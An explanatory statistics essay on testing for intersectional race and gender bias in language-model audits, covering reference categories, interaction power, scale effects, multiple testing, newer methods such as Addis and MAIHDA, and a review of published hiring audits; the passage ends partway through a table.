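Audits often compare models as well as groups, and political scientists have met the same problem in *conjoint experiments*. In these experiments, researchers show people profiles, such as candidates for office, with randomly drawn features. The usual analysis estimates how much each feature raises or lowers support compared with a baseline feature. Researchers then often compare these effects between groups of respondents, such as voters of two parties, to see whether their preferences differ.

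*Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* (Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley, 2019) uses published studies to show that comparing two groups' effects can mislead. The difference between the effects is an interaction, so its sign, size and significance can all depend on the baseline feature. The same problem can arise in an audit that randomises applicants' attributes, since this is a conjoint experiment with a language model as the respondent. The table gives invented scores from two models.

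| | Model A | Model B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| White candidates | 70 | 76 | +6 |
| Black candidates | 74 | 76 | +2 |
| Hispanic candidates | 74 | 72 | −2 |
| Black minus White | +4 | 0 | −4 |
| Black minus Hispanic | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Black minus the model's average | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0 |

Model B treats Black candidates 4 points worse than Model A does when White candidates are the baseline, but 4 points better when Hispanic candidates are the baseline. The same would happen in an audit of race and gender if we replaced Model A with men and Model B with women. The extra effect of being Black for women would be −4 or +4 points, depending on the baseline.

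Leeper and colleagues recommend *marginal means* and a joint test of all the interactions. A marginal mean is the average outcome for every profile with a given feature, whatever its other features. The first three rows of the table are marginal means, and in them Black candidates score 2 points higher with Model B. This is the right figure for an applicant who wants to know which model would give a higher score. It is less useful for judging bias, because Model B scores candidates 2 points higher on average. Relative to each model's own average, Black candidates score the same with both.

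In audits of race and gender, the marginal mean for women averages over all races, so it hides an interaction just as an average effect does. To show the interaction, the researcher has to calculate a mean for each combination of race and gender.

### Interactions without a baseline

Under the usual definition, which group has the interaction depends on the reference category. Egami and Imai (2019), in *Causal Interaction in Factorial Experiments*, point out that any combination sharing a level with the reference automatically gets an interaction of zero. With White men as the reference, White women and Black men get zero and Black women get 0.459 points. With White women as the reference, Black women get zero and Black men get −0.459.

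Their alternative is the *average marginal interaction effect*. The conventional interaction subtracts the effect of each attribute at the baseline level of the other. Theirs subtracts the average effects. For GPT-3.5, with White men as the starting point, the calculation is:

- White women: 0.223 − 0.4525 = −0.230
- Black men: −0.303 + 0.0735 = −0.230
- Black women: 0.379 − 0.4525 + 0.0735 = 0

Black women's figure is zero here despite the interaction because it is measured relative to White men, who depart from the averages by the same amount. Both groups score 0.115 points more than the overall mean and the two average effects predict, while White women and Black men score 0.115 less. Changing the reference category shifts all four groups' figures by the same constant, so Black women's figure is always 0.230 above White women's. Described this way, the interaction in the résumé experiment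 benefits Black women and White men equally.

Egami and Imai prove that the interaction effects under one definition are all zero exactly when those under the other are, so a joint test for any interaction gives the same result under both.

Their version depends instead on the mix of people in the sample, because the average effects depend on it. Suppose 90% of the applicants were men and half were Black. Black women would score 0.207 above the prediction and White women 0.207 below it, while White men would score 0.023 above it and Black men 0.023 below. The averages would mostly reflect how the model treats men, so nearly all the departure from the prediction would show up among women. Egami and Imai suggest using equal shares or the experiment's own shares by default, and the real population's shares when the researcher wants to generalise to that population. For a hiring audit, the population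 would be the employer's applicant pool.

Egami and Imai developed their method for experiments with many attributes, where researchers often use a procedure that sets small effects to zero to avoid mistaking noise for real effects. When the procedure is applied to conventional interactions, the effects it removes can depend on the baseline. Egami and Imai reanalysed an experiment by Carlson in which 547 Ugandan villagers chose between invented presidential candidates. The candidates varied in ethnicity, record, platform and university degree, and the seven kinds of record had no obvious baseline. Egami and Imai found a clear interaction between a candidate's record and whether the candidate shared the voter's ethnicity. Carlson had found that voters favoured candidates of their own ethnicity only when those candidates had a good record.

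For an audit of two races and two genders, the conventional interaction is easier to explain because it is the difference between two gender gaps. Egami and Imai allow for its use and say that the scientific question should determine the choice. Their version is more useful when an audit adds more races, ages or levels of education and a researcher wants to identify which combinations stand out.

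### The case for White men

Many audits start from the hypothesis that a model treats women or Black applicants worse than it treats White men. White men are the comparison group in that hypothesis, so they would qualify as the reference category under Johfre and Freese's first guideline. A hypothesis like this can also justify a single test. If a researcher had predicted before the experiment that the gender gap would differ between Black and White candidates, the z of 2.36 in the invented example would be a fair result, and a joint test would dilute it with comparisons that weren't part of the prediction. The prediction has to come before the results, because a researcher who looks at all six comparisons and then finds a reason for the largest has not tested a hypothesis.

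The comparison can be useful even if the hypothesis is false. GPT-3.5 ranked White men third of four groups, which is easy to see in a table that uses them as the reference. Other audits disagree about which group is favoured. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) found significant discrimination in some systems, especially against Black men. White men are therefore a reasonable reference group, but a researcher cannot assume that they are treated best. American hiring rules avoid that assumption by using the group with the highest selection rate as the benchmark.

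The other argument is that a new audit is easier to compare with earlier experiments on human employers, which measured callbacks for Black names against White names, if it reports the same gap. This is a good reason to report the gap between White and Black men, but a weaker reason to report only gaps that involve White men, because a reader who has every group's mean can calculate any gap.

Another reason to use White people as the reference category in surveys is that they are often the largest group, and comparisons with a large group have smaller standard errors. This reason does not apply to an audit with groups of equal size, such as the GPT-3.5 experiment.

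A study still has to include White men, even if it uses another group as the reference category. As Block, Golder and Golder stress in *Evaluating Claims of Intersectionality*, researchers cannot test an intersectional claim on marginalised groups alone.

### What a table should print

The most useful figures to report are the mean for each intersectional group, its standard error and the number of prompts used. Johfre and Freese show how little space this takes with an example on marriage from the same survey. One version of their table gives only a coefficient of 0.313 for married people. The other gives 6.404 for married people, 6.091 for everyone else and the difference between them, so the reader can tell which group is the reference category.

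An audit with two races and two genders should report the four group means, the gender gap within each race, the race gap within each gender, and the interaction, each with a standard error. An audit with more races should add a joint test of the interaction terms. If an audit also prints coefficients, the table should name the reference category and state how race and gender are coded. Any average effect or mean contrast should be reported with the group shares used to calculate it.

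Readers can work out the remaining comparisons, including their standard errors, if each prompt belongs to only one group and the prompts are independent. The standard error of a gap is then the square root of the sum of the two groups' squared standard errors. Many audits instead run the same résumé under all four identities. A strong résumé then raises all four scores together, so that formula usually overstates the uncertainty of the gaps. Researchers who use this design have to calculate the standard errors from the differences within each résumé and report them, because readers can't recover them from the group means.

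## How to tell an interaction from two effects that add

An interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. Suppose an audit collects N scores, split equally among White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and the scores within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The average gender effect compares N/2 women with N/2 men, so its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. The interaction combines four means of N/4 scores each, so its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N, twice as large. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, an audit needs four times as many scores to detect an interaction as to detect an average effect of the same size.

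The statistician Andrew Gelman gives this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). He expects most interactions to be smaller than the average effect. If an interaction is half as large, the audit needs 16 times as many prompts to estimate it as to estimate the average effect. The table applies his calculation to gender gaps that average 2 points.

| Gender gap, White candidates | Gender gap, Black candidates | Interaction | Data needed, compared with the average effect |
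|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 16 times |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 times |
| 4 | 0 | −4 | the same |
| 6 | −2 | −8 | a quarter |

The figure of 16 is a rule of thumb for effects that differ only a little between groups, and GPT-3.5's résumé scores don't fit it. The interaction there was 0.459 points and the average race effect only −0.074, so the interaction was easier to detect. Doubling the standard error estimated earlier for the average effects gives 0.076 to 0.090 for the interaction, so the interaction is five to six standard errors from zero. With a tenth of the résumés, about 36,000, it would be only 1.6 to 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of significance, while the same average gender effect would still be more than three standard errors from zero.

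Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power, meaning it would detect a true effect of the expected size in 80% of repetitions. An audit with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. In Gelman's simulation, interaction estimates that reached significance were on average more than three times the true size. A significant interaction from a small audit is therefore probably exaggerated, and a non-significant one is weak evidence that the effects of race and gender only add.

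The research-methods blog Data Colada calculates the sample size needed to test whether a gap found in one group is smaller in another. Suppose 100 prompts are enough to establish a gender gap among White candidates, and the gap is 70% smaller among Black candidates. Establishing that the two gaps differ, with the same power, takes 800 prompts.

### Significant for one group but not for another

Many researchers test each group separately instead of testing the interaction. If the result is significant for Black women but not for Black men, they conclude that the model treats the two groups differently. This doesn't follow, because two similar results can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Gelman and Stern gave the standard account of this error in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006).

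Researchers often compare the significance levels of two effects instead of testing the difference between them. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, checked 513 articles from leading journals and found 157 in which the researchers had reason to compare two effects. In 78 of these they tested the difference, and in 79 they made this error at least once. In about a third of the faulty articles, the missing test would clearly have been significant anyway. Data Colada lists the same error among the likely reasons why so many small studies of interactions appear to succeed.

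In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model trained on American hospital notes that predicts a missing word in a sentence. Soetan inserted phrases such as "black female" into 98 sentences from such notes and compared the probability of particular words with their probability for a White man. The word "presented", as in "the patient presented with chest pain", which Soetan classes as passive, was more probable for Black women (t = −2.095, p = 0.050) but not significantly so for Black men (t = −0.979, p = 0.340). Soetan subtracted each group's value from that of White men, so the negative t-values mean that the word was more probable for both groups than for White men. Soetan concludes that the pattern is specific to Black women and calls it the study's clearest demonstration that intersectional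 analysis is necessary.

Soetan did not test the difference between the two gaps, but it can be estimated. The gap for Black women was 0.053, so its standard error was 0.053 / 2.095 = 0.025. If the standard error for Black men was the same, their gap was also about 0.025, and the two gaps differ by 0.028. The reported p-values match a test on about 20 sentences. The result then depends on how closely the two gaps move together from sentence to sentence:

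- If they are unrelated, the difference has t = (2.095 − 0.979) / √2 = 0.79 and p ≈ 0.44.
- If their correlation is 0.5, t is 1.12 and p ≈ 0.28.
- The difference becomes significant only if the correlation is above about 0.86.

The two gaps are probably correlated, because both use the same sentences and the same White male reference. The correlation could even exceed 0.86, since the word "black" appears in both phrases. As Nieuwenhuis and colleagues explain, the separate standard errors of repeated measurements don't show how strongly the measurements are correlated, so a reader can't tell from the published figures whether the correlation is that high.

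Even a significant difference would only establish a gender gap among Black patients. Testing for an interaction also requires the gap between White women and White men, which the paper doesn't give for "presented". If that gap were 0.028 with the same standard error, White women's t-value would be about 1.1 in absolute value, too small to be significant. The additive prediction for Black women would be 0.025 + 0.028 = 0.053, which is what Soetan found. Two effects that are each too small to detect can add up to a significant one, so an additive model will often produce a result that is significant only for Black women.

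Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals can overlap even when the difference is real. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, notes that for independent effects the two intervals together are about 40% wider than the interval for their difference.

### Percentage points, ratios and odds

Whether race and gender interact can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model selects 20% of White men, 30% of White women, 10% of Black men and 20% of Black women.

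| Women compared with men | White candidates | Black candidates | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Ratio of odds | 1.71 | 2.25 | 1.31 |
| Ratio of rejection rates | 0.875 | 0.889 | 1.02 |

For ratios, the interaction is the figure for Black candidates divided by the figure for White candidates, so 1 means no interaction. Odds are the chance of selection divided by the chance of rejection, for example 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 for White men.

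Black women's selection rate of 20% is exactly what the separate effects predict if they add in percentage points. If the effects multiply instead, the predicted rate is 15%, because White women's rate is 1.5 times White men's and Black men's rate is 10%. On the odds scale, the predicted rate is 16%. The actual rate therefore matches the first prediction but exceeds the other two by a quarter or more. The interaction in ratios almost disappears if rejections are counted instead of selections.

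Researchers usually analyse yes-or-no decisions with *logistic regression*, which measures effects in the logarithm of the odds. With 2,000 applicants in each group, a logistic regression on these rates would give an interaction with a p-value of about 0.02, while an ordinary linear regression on the same decisions would give an interaction of zero.

Neither is wrong. Percentage points suit a question about how many people a gap affects. Out of 1,000 applicants from each group, the model selects 100 more women than men within each race. Ratios suit an applicant's question about relative chances, and American rules on hiring compare selection rates as ratios. Readers can choose between the two if an audit gives all four rates, but they usually can't if it gives only the logistic coefficient.

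An interaction that reverses a gap doesn't depend on the choice of scale. GPT-3.5 gave Black men a lower mean score than White men, but gave Black women a higher mean score than White women. Stretching or compressing the scale changes the sizes of those two gaps but not their directions.

### Ceilings, rounding and repeated prompts

A maximum score can produce an interaction even when the underlying effects add. Suppose a model gives a strong White male candidate 94 out of 100, and adds 4 points for a woman and 4 for a Black candidate. A White woman and a Black man each get 98. A Black woman would get 102 but receives 100, so the gender gap is 4 points among White candidates and 2 among Black candidates. The interaction of −2 comes entirely from the ceiling. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo recommended 91% of candidates for an interview, which left little room for any favoured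 group to do better.

Rounding can also create an interaction. GPT-3.5 mostly scored résumés in multiples of five. Suppose its unrounded score for a White man is 81.5, and being a woman and being Black each add 0.6. Either attribute alone gives 82.1, which rounds to 80, but both together give 82.7, which rounds to 85. On this résumé, only Black women appear to get a higher score, and the interaction is 5 points.

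Averaging over many different résumés mostly removes the rounding problem, because some sit just below a rounding point and others just above it. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain the interaction that An, Huang and colleagues found across 361,000 résumés. It could more easily distort the results of an audit that puts every identity on the same application, as Chupilkin's loan experiment did.

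Ten answers to the same prompt contain less information than answers to ten different prompts. If m answers share a prompt and have a correlation of r with each other, the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. With ten answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 answers contain about as much information as 110 independent ones. If the model always gives the same answer to a prompt, repeating the prompt adds no information. The same problem applies to names. Adding résumés to an audit with ten names per group can make its estimate of those names' effect very precise, but the audit still has only ten examples per group of how the model reacts to such names.

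Shared wording can also produce false findings. Rahul and colleagues asked models about invented people in 50 everyday scenes, such as a queue at a public office. In all 13 open models, the largest effect of a scene on individual answers exceeded the largest effect of any identity. When the analysis ignored the scenes, the chance of at least one false finding rose as high as 23.5% in one model, against an intended 5%. Adding the scene to the regression brought that chance back to near 5%.

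### Many tests at once

Soetan compared six words about patients' agency across seven groups, which makes 42 tests. If there were no true gaps and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95⁴², or about 88%.

Soetan used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values of m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k whose p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/m. Every finding up to that rank passes. Soetan reports that all 17 significant findings in the audit passed, including the one for "presented", which has a p-value of 0.050. But a p-value of 0.050 in 17th place can pass only if m is 17 or less. The correction must therefore have covered only the findings that were already significant, which defeats its purpose.

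After the correction is applied to all 42 tests of agency words, four of the eight significant findings remain significant: the lower probabilities of "requested" and "agreed" for Black men and for Black women. "Presented" does not, because its p-value is above 0.0095, the threshold for eighth place. The remaining findings are therefore ones that Black men and Black women share.

### A rule that mistakes addition for interaction

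Some audits call a result intersectional when a group's disadvantage is larger than the disadvantage linked to each of its attributes alone. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul and colleagues show that purely additive effects often satisfy this rule.

In their example, a model rates people's anxiety and depression. Compared with a Hindu man, it rates a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety and a Muslim man 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, a Muslim woman is 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 on depression. Her straight-line distance from the Hindu man is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The rule flags her because 5 is more than both 3 and 4, even though there is no interaction.

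The general condition takes a few lines. Write the two separate effects as arrows u and v, with v no longer than u. If the effects add, the group lies at u + v, and the rule flags it when |u + v| is greater than |u|. Squaring both sides and subtracting |u|² leaves

|v|² + 2(u · v) > 0

where u · v is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between the arrows. For arrows of equal length, the condition holds whenever the angle is below 120°. Effects on unrelated traits are at 90°, so the rule flags them. An audit with a single score has only two directions, up and down, and the rule flags every group whose two effects have the same sign. It would flag Black women in the imaginary model that marks women down by 4 points and Black candidates by 6, where the interaction is zero.

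The rule can also miss a real interaction. Suppose being a woman adds 5 points and being Black subtracts 5. If the two effects only added, Black women would score the same as White men. If they score 3 points lower instead, the interaction is −3, but the rule doesn't flag them because 3 is less than 5.

Audits usually add a significance test, but Rahul and colleagues object to the comparison it makes. One version compares the real answers with copies of the data in which the identity labels are randomly shuffled among the people described. Shuffling removes the separate effects of gender and religion along with any interaction, so real answers that contain only separate effects will still look unusual next to the shuffled copies.

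### Testing against the additive prediction

Rahul and colleagues propose a replacement called Addis, which works in four steps:

1. Fit a regression with a coefficient for every value of every attribute and no product terms. Each person's prediction is the sum of their coefficients and a constant.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual answers and average what is left over each group. The length of this average is the group's distance from the additive prediction.
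3. Make artificial datasets by keeping every prediction and randomly reversing the sign of each person's leftover. An interaction pushes the leftovers in a group the same way, so the reversals cancel it. The separate effects stay in the predictions.
4. Do this 2,000 times, recalculating the distances and adjusting them for group size. Record the largest in each artificial dataset, and flag a real group only if its adjusted distance exceeds 95% of these maxima.

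The regression includes every attribute because a group might by chance contain more poor people than usual, and the effect of poverty would then look like an interaction. The final step uses the largest distance so that the chance of even one false flag across all the tests is about 5%.

In an audit with two races and two genders in equal numbers, all four groups are equally far from the additive prediction, as they were in GPT-3.5's résumé scores. Addis can detect that race and gender interact in such an audit, but can't single out one group as the cause.

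To compare Addis with the older rule, Rahul and colleagues built 150 datasets from three models' real answers, keeping the separate effects but removing any interaction. Each dataset had 738 groups to test, and any flag was a false positive because no interactions remained. The researchers then added interactions of known size and counted how many each method found.

| Method | False flags per dataset | Datasets with any false flag | Planted interactions found |
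|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule, shuffled labels | 66.1 | 100% | 48% |
| Older rule, reversed leftovers | 0.03 | 2.7% | 32% |
| Addis | 0.09 | 8.7% | 84% |

Replacing the shuffled labels nearly eliminates the older rule's false flags, but the rule then misses two-thirds of the interactions. It still measures distance from the average person instead of from the additive prediction.

The 84% figure somewhat overstates Addis's performance, because the planted interactions were copies of ones it had already found in real answers. Its advantage also depends on measuring many traits at once. In a separate test with large interactions, Addis found 97% of those at a right angle to the group's additive shift, while the repaired rule found 35%. When the interaction pointed along the shift, the repaired rule found 93% and Addis 90%. An audit of a single résumé score would gain less from Addis, because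 with only one measurement an interaction can't be at a right angle to the shift.

In the simpler case where Rahul and colleagues planted an interaction in only one questionnaire item, ordinary interaction regressions on each item detected 97% of the planted interactions, while Addis detected 53%. However, about half of the regressions' flags were false. These regressions used standard errors that allow the noise to differ between groups. With classical standard errors, they produced a false flag in every dataset of individual items with no planted interaction.

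### What Addis found in 13 models

For the audit, Rahul and colleagues created 10,000 Indian personas, short descriptions of invented people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, wealth, religion and caste. Models rated each persona on 82 questionnaire items, such as "This person is the life of the party". The main results cover 13 open models with up to 24 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, Phi and Qwen families.

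On trait scores such as extraversion and anxiety, the older rule with shuffled labels flagged 7.1% of the 738 groups in an average model, or about 52. Addis flagged 3.0%, or about 22. Only about nine groups were flagged by both, so Addis doesn't simply apply a stricter version of the same test.

Gender identity combined with sexual orientation was the largest source of interactions in every model. All 13 models rated queer transgender personas as more extraverted than adding the two labels' separate effects would predict. The differences were small. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 21, a typical model rated these personas 0.28 points lower than predicted.

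This interaction was more consistent in where it appeared than in its direction. With the original wording, 10 of the 13 models attributed less anxiety to queer transgender personas than the sum of the labels' separate effects would predict. Rahul and colleagues then tested 12 models with two rewordings of the prompts, and the pattern held in five models with one rewording and in one model with the other. About half of the groups that Addis had flagged were significant again in a fresh sample of personas. A single flagged group is therefore weak evidence of an interaction, and a claim that two identities compound or cancel each other's effects needs to be tested with more than one wording.

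The audit has no race attribute, so its results matter here mainly as a test of method. It also measures the traits a model attributes to a person, and a higher extraversion rating isn't in itself a harm.

Rounded answers are a more serious limitation, because the models answered in whole numbers on four- or five-point scales. When Rahul and colleagues rounded artificial answers in the same way, Addis raised at least one false flag in 20% of datasets with nothing planted. That figure doesn't count flags on groups where rounding alone had created a detectable interaction. Counting those as false, as the pre-registered plan specified, raises it to 40%. When the researchers kept the rounded noise but made the average answers exactly additive, the rate fell to 4.7%. So the extra flags came from interactions that rounding created, as in the résumé that went from 80 to 85.

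### Changing two labels in one persona

Forty-seven combinations of caste and wealth had fewer than 50 personas each, too few for Addis to test. Rahul and colleagues turned to a design that works without large groups. They took a persona and made four versions of it, one with the original labels, two with a single label changed, and one with both changed. Everything else stayed the same. The interaction is the usual formula applied within the persona:

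both changed − first changed − second changed + original

Like any paired audit, this removes the differences between personas. The table gives the overall size of the interaction in the median model.

| Labels changed | Typical size | Models in which it exceeded the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Man to transgender person, heterosexual to queer | 2.36 | 13 of 13 |
| Man to woman, heterosexual to queer | 0.68 | 5 of 13 |
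| Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor working class | 2.10 | 12 of 13 |
| Adult to senior citizen, middle class to upper middle class | 0.47 | yardstick |

Rahul and colleagues use as their baseline the interaction between two small changes that they did not expect to interact. This is a stricter test than comparing with zero, since almost any two changes to a prompt will interact a little.

The four-version test confirmed the gender and orientation result and found an interaction between caste and class that the main audit had missed. Models rated a poor working-class Dalit as more conscientious than the separate effects of the two labels would add up to. Audits that run the same résumé under all four combinations of race and gender already use this design.

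The published method HInter flags a problem when changing both labels alters the answer but changing either one alone does not. On these personas, it flagged every pair of changes in every model, including the yardstick. It also flagged nearly every item in simulated data with no interaction. Two small effects can add up to push an answer over a rounding point that neither reaches alone, and HInter counts this as a hidden intersectional failure.

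### MAIHDA

Health researchers often compare dozens of intersectional groups, some very small, and many use *multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (MAIHDA). It starts from an additive regression, as Addis does, and gives each group its own departure from the prediction. But it treats the departures as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's spread from all the groups together.

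Multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA) pulls each group's estimate towards the additive prediction, most strongly when the group is small. It multiplies the group's observed departure from that prediction by τ² / (τ² + σ²/n), where τ² is the variance of the true departures, σ² is the variance of scores within the group, and n is the number of people in it. If τ² = 1 and σ² = 100, an observed departure of 3 points becomes an estimate of 1 point in a group of 50 people and 2.5 points in a group of 500.

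Researchers usually fit the model twice, first without the separate effects of race, gender and other attributes and then with them. The drop in variance between groups from the first fit to the second measures how much of the inequality the separate effects explain. This can be more informative than a list of flagged groups, because it can show that the differences between groups are large but almost entirely additive.

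MAIHDA did poorly in Rahul and colleagues' benchmark, which used it to flag individual groups. When answers were rounded and no interactions were planted, it raised a false flag in 96.7% of datasets, compared with 20% for Addis. When large interactions were planted, MAIHDA found 76% of them and Addis found 78%, but only 28% of MAIHDA's flags were correct, compared with 72% of Addis's. On the models' real answers, both methods found the main interactions between gender identity and orientation in nearly every model. MAIHDA flagged more groups overall.

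The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAIHDA. Rahul and colleagues ran it as published, without correcting for testing hundreds of groups, and on only 30 datasets because it is slow. They also ran it only on rounded answers, where every method made more errors. The benchmark is good evidence against using uncorrected MAIHDA to pick out groups, but it did not test how well MAIHDA measures the additive share of inequality.

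MAIHDA adds little when there are only two races and two genders. After the regression fits the overall mean and the two average effects, the four group means leave only one number, the interaction, and one number is not enough to estimate the spread of a bell curve. The product term in an ordinary regression measures that interaction directly.

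## Hiring experiments that signal race and gender by name

When An, Huang and colleagues signalled race and gender only through applicants' names, GPT-3.5 scored Black women highest and Black men lowest. Other name-based hiring audits have found a strong preference for White names, a modest preference for women and Black applicants, or almost no difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites another audit, with over 750,000 prompts, in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured White women's names. These audits differ in type of model, task, names and comparison groups, and most report no test of whether race and gender interact.

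### Shortlists from embedding models

*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) reports the strongest preference for White names. Wilson and Caliskan tested three *embedding models*, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. An employer could use such a model to find the résumés closest to a job advertisement without asking a chatbot to evaluate them. All three models are based on Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023.

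Wilson and Caliskan collected 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, including chief executives, engineers and secondary school teachers. They added a name to each résumé, using 20 first names for each of the four groups. They used the surname Williams for all of them because an American called Williams is about as likely to be Black as White. For each model and occupation, they shortlisted the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. They then used a chi-square test to check whether one group had significantly more than its equal share of the shortlist.

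Three models and nine occupations make 27 tests for race and 27 for gender. White names had the larger share in 23 of the race tests (85.1%). Wilson and Caliskan give 8.6% for Black names, which isn't a whole number of tests out of 27 (two would be 7.4% and three 11.1%). In the gender tests, women's names had the larger share in 3 (11.1%) and men's names in 14, and the other 10 showed no significant difference.

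These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants. If every shortlist were 51% White and 49% Black, and the samples were large enough to make that gap significant, White names would lead in 100% of tests. The 27 tests also overlap, because they reuse the same names and all three models derive from the same base model. One of the models is a further-trained version of another. So 23 results in the same direction are weaker evidence than 23 independent experiments would be.

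Wilson and Caliskan also compared pairs of intersectional groups, again with 27 tests for each pair.

| Pair | First group led | Second group led | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and White men | 7 | 5 | 15 |

The audit leaves out the two pairs of groups that differ in both race and gender, so it doesn't show how Black women compare with White men.

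Wilson and Caliskan conclude that adding the race and gender biases together does not explain the intersectional biases. They don't test this directly, because they never compare the gender gap among Black candidates with the gap among White candidates. Women led in 18 tests among Black candidates and in 7 among White candidates, but counts of significant results don't show that the gaps differ.

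The table does contain evidence of an interaction, though. White men led Black men in all 27 combinations of model and occupation, but Black women led White women in seven of them, and both gaps are significant in those seven. Purely additive effects of race and gender can't produce that reversal. For the other 20 combinations, the counts aren't enough to determine whether race and gender interact.

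The size of the interaction is also unknown, because Wilson and Caliskan compared each pair in its own pool, with its own top 10%, so the results don't give four comparable selection rates. The separate pools may also help explain why men's names led far more often than women's when the races were pooled, even though women's names led more often within each race.

### Chat models that favour women and non-White applicants

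Several audits of chat models found gaps in the other direction. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. The researchers made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and titles, and removed details that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband.

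Eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, rated each applicant from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). They generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White applicants. The gaps were smaller for the two Mistral models. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the team reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia.

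The regression behind these results has terms for gender and race, with men and White people as the reference categories, but no interaction term, so its gender coefficient averages the gender gap across four races. Because the models received every application under all eight identities, the existing data could show whether that gap varies by race.

Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the last stage of training, in which developers teach a model to give desirable answers, may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. That might explain part of why their results differ from those of Wilson and Caliskan, who tested models further trained for tasks such as finding similar documents. The two audits also used different names, which matters a great deal.

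Karvonen and Marks (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025) show how much the result can depend on the rest of the prompt. They gave eight models real résumés from information technology workers, changed the name and pronouns, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates between Black and White candidates were close to zero.

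Karvonen and Marks then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and text from its careers page. With Meta's text, the gap for Mistral Small rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these three models for their reasoning before they answered removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. That last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. Gender gaps were generally smaller, and whenever gaps appeared they favoured Black and female candidates.

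The praise for diversity on Meta's careers page doesn't appear to explain the gaps, which persisted at similar sizes after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages. The models' stated reasons don't explain them either, since none mentioned race or gender. In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on the same résumé, giving plausible reasons both times. The two names differ in both the race and the gender they signal, so this example can't show which of the two mattered.

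### Editing race and gender inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by changing the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while reading a prompt. Their method works in three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ in race and average the activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u that tracks race. Texts that differ in gender give a second direction.
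2. For each direction, find the midpoint b between the two groups' average positions along it.
3. While the model reads a résumé, replace each activation v with v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u, where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. Do the same for the gender direction.

Since u has length 1, the edit along a single direction moves every candidate to the same position b, whatever the name. On four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The directions came from an artificial dataset but also worked on real résumés. They also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network.

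The edit uses one race direction and one gender direction, so it may leave an interaction in place. If a model represents something specific to Black women, beyond what it represents for women and for Black people, any part of this outside the two directions remains after the edit. The race and gender gaps could then both be zero even though the model favored White men and Black women over White women and Black men. Karvonen and Marks measured the two gaps separately and left intersectional bias to future work, for which they suggested editing a larger set of directions.

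### Comparing every group with a résumé that has no name

When White men are the reference category, their coefficient is zero by definition. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) instead compares every group against the same résumé with "Name Redacted" in place of a name, so White men can score above or below the baseline like any other group.

Webster submitted three fictitious résumés to the free versions of eight platforms, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Some platforms had "fast" and "slow" versions, which brought the total to 13 systems. Each system scored the résumés from 1 to 100 under Black, Hispanic and White names, with a fresh chat for each score. The table shows the average difference in score from the redacted version of a human resources manager's résumé.

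| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | −6.0 | +2.0 |
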